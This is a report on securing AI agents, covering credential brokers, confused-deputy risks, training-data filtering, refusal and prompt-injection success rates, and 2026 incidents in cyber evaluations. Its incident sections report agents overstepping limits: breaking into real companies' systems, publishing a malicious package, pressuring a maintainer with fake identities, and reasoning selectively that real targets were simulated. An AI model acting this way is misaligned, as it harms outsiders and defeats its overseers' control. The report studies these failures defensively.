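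Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler then overwrote the billing records. The user did not need to read the file or obtain anyone's password.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own permission for the statistics file and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it could not specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not choose it for the output. Giving the compiler a list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because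 the directory held other sensitive files and the list would have needed an update for each new one.

When an agent uses a broker, each can become a confused deputy. The agent holds its user's authority and may follow instructions planted in a web page, while the broker holds the credential's authority and may carry out a bad request from the agent. Capabilities help when the requester lacks permission, but they help less when it has permission and makes the request for the wrong purpose. For example, the release agent's job includes requesting signatures, so it would properly hold a capability to request them even if it submitted a harmful file.

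*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. In token theft, an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else. With a confused deputy, the token stays in place, but planted text leads the agent to use it for the attacker's goal. The paper also considers agents that gain permissions beyond what their task requires, and compromised sub-agents with overly broad permissions.

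Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token each time one agent delegates work to another. They compared it with a setup in which all agents shared one broad token and the model decided what was allowed. That setup failed against all four threats, while the broker blocked all four and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach every action with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The tests did not use a live model. Both researchers work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

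The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 shows how much narrow permissions can achieve, but these figures measure reachable actions, not harm. The paper defines a confused deputy as being authorized to do what it does, so a broker that enforces permissions can block only misuse that goes beyond the delegated task. If the task is to have a release signed, the agent can still have a harmful release signed.

### DigiNotar's signing keys

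People have misused well-guarded signing keys in the same way. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed digital documents browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. Anyone who can get false certificates signed in such a company's name can impersonate websites.

Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the investigation, says that DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a physically secured room, in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs with them on request. The databases on the eight certificate servers appeared to contain only references to the keys. Staff activated a key with a smartcard.

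An intruder entered the outer part of DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, and reached the certificate servers on July 1. The intruder eventually compromised all eight servers, but issuing a certificate also required an active key in the module. Some keys were always active so that the servers could automatically sign updated lists of revoked certificates. On July 10 the intruder issued the first false certificate. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. One of them, for Google's websites, was used in an attack on users at about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and in September a court declared the company bankrupt.

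The intruder could get signatures without copying a key, because software on the compromised servers could already ask the module to sign. A test limited to attempts to extract keys from the module would not have revealed this danger.

Fox-IT could clear only one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, the one that issued certificates for card payments in shops. A limit on use had protected its key, because nobody could activate the key without a smartcard that had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion. DigiNotar had no records of when the other keys had been active. The module lost its logs whenever someone switched it off, and the servers' logs were on machines that the intruder controlled. DigiNotar first noticed the false certificates through a routine test that compared issued certificates with its office records. The test had stopped working, and staff restored it only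 on July 19.

### SUDP: approving each use

Two designs from 2026 have separate goals for keeping a secret and for limiting its use. Yu and colleagues' Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) assumes an attacker may control the agent completely. The attacker wins by either extracting the secret or causing an operation the user did not authorize.

The agent proposes an operation, and the broker adds a random number that works only once. The user's own device displays the operation. If the user approves it with a passkey, a credential stored on the device, the device computes

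β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

and signs the result. Here o is the full description of the operation, r is the random number, the label identifies the purpose of the signature, and ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end. H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of its input. The same passkey step generates the key that unlocks the stored secret. The broker recomputes β from the description it has received and checks the signature. It then unlocks the secret, performs the operation and returns only the result to the agent. If anyone changes the operation after approval, β changes too and the signature no longer matches.

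SUDP has seven security properties. The first three in the table limit use, and the other four protect the secret.

| Property | What it requires | How SUDP enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to the user's approval | The broker checks the passkey signature |
| Operation binding | An approval covers only the operation described | The signature covers a fingerprint of the full description |
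| Use boundedness | Use stays within the approved limits | The signed description includes an expiry time and a maximum number of uses |
| Confidentiality if the agent is compromised | Control of the agent does not reveal the secret | The agent holds only a label for the secret |
| Confidentiality if storage is breached | A copy of the broker's stored data does not reveal the secret | The data is encrypted, and unlocking it requires the user's passkey |
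| Confidentiality if memory is exposed | Reading the broker's memory during use does not reveal the secret | SUDP does not enforce this alone; it needs hardware that shields the memory |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is useless in others | The broker renews its encryption keys, and the service must replace and revoke old secrets |

Yu and colleagues used these properties to rate four existing secret managers and credential brokers. None had operation binding or use boundedness, though three protected the secret from a compromised agent, at least in some configurations or with outside support. Five protocols for delegating authority to agents had the opposite gap, because all of them left reusable credentials with the agent. The ratings are based on public documentation and SUDP's own strict definitions, so they do not rank the products' overall security. They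 do show that protecting a secret and limiting its use are often separate engineering tasks.

Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has the first four properties in the table under standard cryptographic assumptions and three practical conditions. The description must include every detail that affects what the operation may do, the user's device must display it faithfully, and the agent must not be able to add such details after approval. A payment request that left out the recipient, for example, would violate the first condition.

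SUDP does not check whether an operation is wise, so if the user approves a dangerous one, the broker carries it out. The description of a signing request has to include a fingerprint of the exact file. This would ensure that the release agent's broker signed the file the user had approved, but the user could not tell from the fingerprint whether the file was harmful. Users can also approve unlimited use until a deadline, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. The service's reply also needs attention because it may contain sensitive data or even a new credential.

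The researchers have built a working version, run test suites on it and demonstrated the whole process with the broker and the agent as separate programs. A request through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. They simulated the passkey in software, so these times exclude how long a user takes to decide. They leave computer-assisted analysis of the protocol and a study of how much approval work it creates for users for future work.

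### CapSeal: narrow requests through a broker

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, replace the user's signature with rules that the broker applies. Their design has four goals.

- Non-disclosure: the agent never obtains the secret or anything equivalent. Only the broker handles the secret in readable form.
- Constrained use: every request stays within a narrow permission. For web requests, the broker checks the type, destination, size and structure. For commands on remote computers, it checks the computer's identity, the user account, the command and its arguments.
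- Resistance to replay: nobody can capture a request and reuse it elsewhere. The broker ties permissions to one session and checks each request's sequence number, one-time number and timestamp.
- Accountability: the broker records events in a log with cryptographic links that reveal tampering.

Jin and colleagues chose not to let agents freely request signatures made with a remote-login key, because misuse of such an interface is hard to limit. Instead, their broker runs an approved command itself. A broker that signs any file the release agent submits would be similar to the interface they rejected.

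CapSeal was tested against two baselines that gave the agent its secrets directly. In trials with prompts designed to extract a key for a web service, both baselines leaked the key every time and CapSeal never did. None of the three systems leaked a remote-login key. The web results are clear evidence that CapSeal prevents disclosure.

The tests of constrained use are much less informative. The prompts were designed to make the agent contact forbidden destinations or run forbidden commands, and no attempt succeeded on any system, including the baselines. By Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion, this result is almost no evidence that CapSeal's limits work, because the baselines got the same result without them. The trials also covered only requests outside the agent's permissions, so they provide no information about harmful requests that the permissions allow.

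All systems completed every harmless task, and CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. CapSeal does not yet store secrets in special hardware or publish the log to an outside record. Jin and colleagues have not fully tested remote commands on real network hosts.

### Tokens that limit use as well as theft

A company can also restrict the credential itself. A scoped token permits only certain actions, and an expiring token stops working after a set time. Unlike secrecy, both restrictions apply to the agent as well as to a thief. If a payment service limits a token to ten payments of at most $50 each, the agent can spend no more than $500 with it, whatever instructions it follows. This limit on the agent's behavior still holds if the token leaks.

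Limits on the number of uses also help with the part of the risk that secrecy leaves open. If a token allows m uses, and each has a probability of at most q of causing the harm, then

P(harm through permitted use) ≤ m × q

If q is 1 in 1,000, limiting a token to 20 uses gives a bound of 2%, while allowing 1,000 uses gives a bound of 100%, which provides no assurance. Keeping the token secret changes neither m nor q. A company still needs evidence for q, which may come from checks on each request or from tests of the agent.

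Some protections for tokens deal only with theft.

| Measure | If someone steals the token | If the agent misuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding the token to one machine or program | It does not work elsewhere | No effect |
| Short lifetime | The thief has less time | The agent has less time, but may need only seconds |
| Narrow scope | The thief can do less | The agent can do less |
| Maximum number of uses | The thief can act fewer times | The agent can act fewer times |
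| Revocation | The company can end the theft's effects once it notices | The company can stop further misuse once it notices |

Dantuluri and Sundi likewise list binding as a defense only against theft, and narrow scope as a defense against confused deputies. Binding also depends on reliably identifying the machine or program that presents the token. In their tests, a stolen token worked for an attacker who could present the victim's identity.

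Anthropic combines several of these measures in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine receives a reduced-permission token for a single session, and revoking that token does not affect the user's credentials.

A person or a system also has to choose the token's scope. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that choose permissions by comparing their meaning with that of the task, which may mean relying on a model's judgment. Cryptography can prevent an agent from adding permissions to a token when passing it on, but it cannot correct a scope that was too broad from the start.

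## Removing knowledge from a model, and training it to refuse

Secret isolation keeps a few strings of characters from an agent. A developer can withhold far more by controlling what the model learns, for example by deleting texts about dangerous viruses from its training data. This is a confidentiality control. The developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse requests that would use it, which is a behavioral control. A user who asks a dangerous question may not be able to tell which control is in use, because the model gives no dangerous answer in either case.

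### How developers carry out each safeguard

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, and it picks up most of its factual knowledge. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, usually first with example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

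Data filtering uses software to find unwanted material in a text collection and remove it before training. In unlearning, a developer further trains a model that has already learned the material, to suppress what it learned. Refusal training is a part of post-training in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones, so that it learns to distinguish them.

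*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered data and trained for safety in separate steps. Their filters removed duplicate text, which models tend to memorize, along with sexual content and sensitive personal information. For the safety training, they trained a copy of the pretrained model on data about the principles it should follow. They then used this copy and a second model, trained for general ability, as teachers for the final model. The filters did not yet include detection tailored to individual harms, so if Beam declines to explain a cyberattack, it is probably because of its safety training rather than a lack of knowledge.

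| | Data filtering | Unlearning | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer changes | The text the model learns from | A trained model, to suppress knowledge | A trained model, to make it decline certain requests |
| What the safeguard limits | What the model knows | What the model knows or can readily use | What the model tends to do |
| Usual test | Exam questions on the removed subject, before and after retraining | The same | The share of harmful requests the model declines, and of harmless ones it wrongly declines |
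| If the information appears in the prompt | The model can use it | Depends on the method | The model may still decline |

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering works and how long its effects last. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. One model learned from the full text collection, and others from versions without documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

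The filter had two stages. A program first compared each document with a list of technical terms that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further review. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on 198,184 documents to separate worrying biology from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model.

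For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term list had flagged, 8.42% of the total. They tried the classifier in a shorter final phase, where it roughly halved the share of documents removed.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. It covers knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. However, a model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer. The unfiltered model was trained only until it reached 50%, so on the full benchmark its knowledge would have been hard to tell apart from this shortcut. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answers alone. They also built a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately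 and cannot compare the options.

On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general benchmarks, which cover subjects from law to everyday physical reasoning, did not fall. These models had no refusal training, so refusals cannot explain their low biology scores.

The researchers then retrained the models on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning far longer than models with earlier safeguards, which usually failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not much in absolute terms, and they think suitable text might be harder to obtain than computing time. They also caution that such a test shows only a minimum for how badly a model could behave, since a different retraining method might recover more of the removed knowledge.

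They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that adjusts a trained model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal activity it once did, while harmless text still does. Before any retraining, the two methods performed about equally well. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the models were trained further, even on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Businesses often train models further on their own documents, so they could undo this safeguard by accident. The knowledge had probably never left the model, since it returned so easily. A safety case should therefore treat this kind of unlearning more like a trained disposition than missing knowledge, unless retraining tests show otherwise.

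The researchers also tried to implant false beliefs about biology, rather than just leave the models ignorant, by adding false texts to the training data. This failed, and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the test questions.

### Choosing what to remove

A filter has to recognize unwanted text, and it can miss some of that text or discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target material but discarded more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was on target. At these rates, a filter that removed 8 million of 100 million documents would discard about 4.5 million harmless ones and miss about 70,000 unwanted ones.

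Developers can instead direct unwanted knowledge into a chosen group of parameters during training, then delete those parameters. Unwanted knowledge from unlabeled documents tends to end up in the same parameters. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, such methods have worked when developers identified only half of the harmful samples, while filtering fails at that level.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a finer filter that removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. It also worked better on larger models. For their largest models, reaching a given level of medical ability took about 7,000 times as much compute as without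 the filter.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other research groups that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text.

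### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still understand and use facts it lacks if they are supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers. They gave each model the questions once alone and once with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well when they were given the passage.

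An agent can often get information from outside the model by searching the web, opening documents and reading the results of its tool calls. Filtering the training data keeps information out of the model's memory, but copies remain on websites and in libraries. Even if the model does not know something at the start of a task, the agent may therefore have found it ten minutes later.

O'Brien and colleagues note that this concern is limited when dangerous information is easy to find by searching, because the model then adds little to what a person could find without it. This is a fair reply if the worry is that a person will misuse an agent, but a weaker one if the agent misbehaves by itself or follows planted instructions, because then no person needs to look for the information.

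Circuit breaking helped here, although it had done badly under retraining. Models with both safeguards largely failed to answer the biology questions even when given the passage. But no combination of safeguards withstood all of the researchers' tests. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could keep sensitive reference works in a database and open it only to trusted users. For everyone else, the confidentiality control would then cover what the model can look up as well as what it learned in training, provided the agent could not find the same material elsewhere.

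### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported the results of removing cyberattack material from the training of a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it where Moonshot cannot monitor it. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so the company did not retrain from scratch on filtered pretraining data.

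Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during post-training. It traced the increase to security content in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both from the public version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of what the program runs. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%.

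The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3. The released model still succeeds at these tasks more than twice as often as Kimi K3, so someone who read only that Moonshot had removed the hacking data might wrongly think the model cannot hack. Maier considers the comparison valuable because developers rarely publish results with and without a safeguard, but calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests.

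Removal achieved much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*, and there are three possible explanations. First, Moonshot worked on a model that had already finished pretraining, and whatever Kimi K3 knew about security was still in it. Second, exploiting a flaw draws heavily on general programming skill, which the company wanted to keep. Third, the test supplied the source code and a hint, much like the biology questions that came with a passage. No experiment has separated these explanations, but all of them would apply to most coding agents.

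A model's skill at a task and its willingness to help with it can also vary independently. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, but it helped with such work without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its modest score therefore reflected limited skill rather than refusals.

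### How often agents refuse harmful tasks

AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test of whether models would carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Developers now run newer tests and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, covers tests of the model as a coding agent and as a computer operator, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often. These results are probably connected, since attackers and defenders often ask for similar things. A refusal rate for malicious requests means little without the rate of help on legitimate tasks, because a model that refused everything would also refuse every malicious request.

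Refusal rates also vary by model version and subject. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from the same month, reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious agent tasks at rates similar to those of other recent Claude models. However, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify.

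If the company in our example upgraded the model behind its release agent, the evidence about the signing key would remain valid, because the broker would not have changed. But the company would need new tests to support any claim about the agent's refusals.

### Resistance to planted instructions

Developers also train models to ignore instructions planted in the material they read. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the attacker's instructions. The Decoder reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with a single attempt and 63% of the time with 100 attempts. The later Opus 4.7 was far more resistant.

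Results for newer models depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat describes tests in which an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 5.5% after 15 attempts against the same model on a more general benchmark, and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in a chat. Its average failure rate was 3.77% when the instructions were in emails, web pages or files, where agents usually encounter them.

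| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan benchmark for agents | About 0.1% after 1 attempt, 5 to 6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% after 1 attempt, or 2.09% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
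| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark for planted instructions | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark for planted instructions | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with planted instructions | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a ranking. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card, but Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

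The zero for browsers is encouraging but does not mean that attacks are impossible. If the 129 scenarios are independent and representative, we can be 95% confident that less than about 2.3% of such scenarios are vulnerable.

The number of attempts matters as much as the rate for one. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

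1 − (1 − p)^n

For Opus 4.5, with p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.7, it gives about 10% after 100 attempts, against a measured 5 to 6%. This is likely because attempts succeed early in some scenarios and never succeed in others, so many of the extra attempts achieve nothing. If so, a company whose agent works in one of the weaker scenarios faces a much higher risk than the published average suggests.

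These rates can serve as evidence for q, the probability that a permitted use of a token causes harm, but they are high for a demanding safety case. If a successful attack led to unacceptable harm, a single attack with a 0.1% chance of success would carry 20 times the risk that the RobotCorp draft allows for malice, which is 1 in 20,000.

### Taking a refusal for ignorance

A model may refuse to answer a question even when it has the knowledge to do so. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, including classifiers that monitor its conversations. Mythos is available to approved organizations and has looser safeguards. Mythos may therefore fully answer a request that Fable blocks, though both have the same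 knowledge.

By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge. Suppose the model gives no dangerous answer to a question. This would happen every time if the model lacked the knowledge, and 95% of the time if it had the knowledge but refused 95% of such questions. The weight of the evidence is therefore (1 − 0.95) ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 0.03, where the maximum is 1.

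Testers can avoid the problem by measuring ability on a version of the model that does not refuse. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions for this purpose. It used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found it more capable than Opus 5. If the testers had used the released model, they could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of ability.

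Evidence from retraining is stronger. If a model still fails after thousands of steps of training on the missing subject, it is unlikely to have hidden knowledge of that subject. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues see filtering as a possible basis for inability arguments, which are arguments that a model cannot cause a harm even if it tries.

### Taking missing knowledge for an inability to act

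The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent cannot cause a harm because its underlying model has been correctly shown to lack the related knowledge. The agent could still cause the harm if it can look the information up, as the biology questions with passages showed, or if the harm never required that knowledge.

Suppose the company's release agent uses a model whose developer removed every text about malicious software from the training data. The model answers questions about viruses poorly, even after retraining. An outsider slips harmful code into a change, and a hurried employee approves it. The agent then releases the new version as usual, because doing so requires no knowledge of malicious software. The agent could also release a version with an ordinary programming error that deletes customers' files.

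Ignorance might even make such a release more likely, because an agent that knows nothing about malicious code would struggle to notice it. Some researchers have similarly suggested that models may need to understand harmful conduct to resist it. The evidence on this is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still be aligned on the removed subject, so a model may be able to learn how to respond to a topic it knows little about. But recognizing a dangerous request is easier than finding a few harmful lines in a large program. A company that relies on its agent to review code would need to test that ability directly before choosing a filtered model.

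## What the agent is told about where it is running

Training determines what an agent knows before it starts work. Once it is running, developers also influence what it believes about its surroundings through the prompt, the names of files and servers, and the information they leave out. For example, a company might tell its release agent that it is practicing on a copy of the update server, or test the agent without telling it.

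Hiding facts about an agent's surroundings from it is a confidentiality control. A false statement about them both withholds the truth and gives the agent a false belief. Neither limits what the agent's requests can do. If someone has mistakenly connected the practice setup to the real update server, the agent's releases will reach customers whatever it believes. Believing that nothing around it is real may also make harm more likely, because the agent has less reason to be careful.

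### Anthropic's four incidents

Security testers often measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice target to retrieve secret information, the "flag". In 2026 Anthropic ran such exercises in environments built by a partner company, Irregular. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open, and neither company had noticed. The prompts also did not state which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

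In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations. In August the company found a fourth, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

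| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its surroundings were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Briefly considered that the internet was real, then settled on a simulation |
| Internal research model | Lost contact with its target, attacked neighboring systems and got into one | Ran tests, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, and stopped after it recognized a real company |
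| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered the systems of a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and copied and changed user data | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, could not end the task, and broke into an outsider's machine | Treated the machine as part of the exercise, though it never called its surroundings simulated |

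In July Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational mistakes. Its models had believed, "arguably reasonably," that the systems they found were simulated, because the prompt had described them that way. The company was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, the internal one, had stopped on its own.

Anthropic changed its explanation in September. In its fuller assessment, it says the configuration error exposed the models to the internet, but it attributes their conduct to two faults in the models. The first is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and the second is recklessness, which means continuing to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

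The main reason for the change was a comparison between what Mythos 5 wrote during the incident and what it could recognize. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labeled only 1% of them in its reasoning as signs of the real internet. It treated 72% as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The model therefore had the evidence and could interpret it, but reached a different conclusion while pursuing the task.

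Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of answers. The rate later fell to nearly zero and was still that low when the model published. When researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the rate was 27%, compared with 13% otherwise. An agent's own statements are therefore poor evidence of what its developers have hidden from it.

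METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published its findings. METR published a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

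### Replaying the incidents with better information

If the false belief caused the harm, correcting it should prevent the harm. Anthropic tested this by resampling. Researchers took a transcript up to a chosen moment, edited what the model had seen, and had the model continue from there many times, usually with another model simulating the replies to its tool calls. This shows how a change in information affects the model's next steps, but not how it would have behaved if it had known the truth from the start, because its earlier actions are still in the transcript.

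Stronger evidence that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, this evidence raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

Telling the model outright worked better. When the researchers added one line saying the server was a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan. But in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated registry where it could publish the package instead.

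A reminder about which systems were in scope also worked, as long as it was recent. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. Without a reminder it never stopped. A company that states the limits only once, at the start of a 30-hour task, should therefore not expect the statement to keep its full effect.

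Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, so further evidence made little difference. What mattered was whether it believed it had permission.

| What the researchers added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Runs in which the model acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | About 23%, almost all of it reading only |
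| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When asked about its authority, Opus 4.7 initially said in 75% of answers that it was authorized. When the researchers then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. The question had apparently not come up during the task, since in replays it appeared in the model's reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

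The internal research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, turned out to be partly luck. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never did so when they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, but always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. In one version of the replay, the instructions offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

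For both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, explicit limits on what the agent was allowed to do had more effect than realistic details about its surroundings. But the agent's tendency to follow such limits comes from training and can weaken quickly, as the fading effect of the scope reminder shows. A safety case that cites the prompt as a safeguard would need tests of whether the agent still complies late in a long task, after it has met obstacles.

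### An agent that had internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but there the internet connection was deliberate. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It wanted to measure what the models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

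AISI ran its hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Across ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44.

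In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic, stopped the runs within about an hour, and has found no resulting harm.

AISI had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope. Agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain their behavior.

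In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the summer's incidents as one kind of failure. Anthropic connected its agents to the internet by accident, whereas AISI did so on purpose. The agents in AISI's test could therefore cause trouble even if they were right about their internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real." The agent still appears to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

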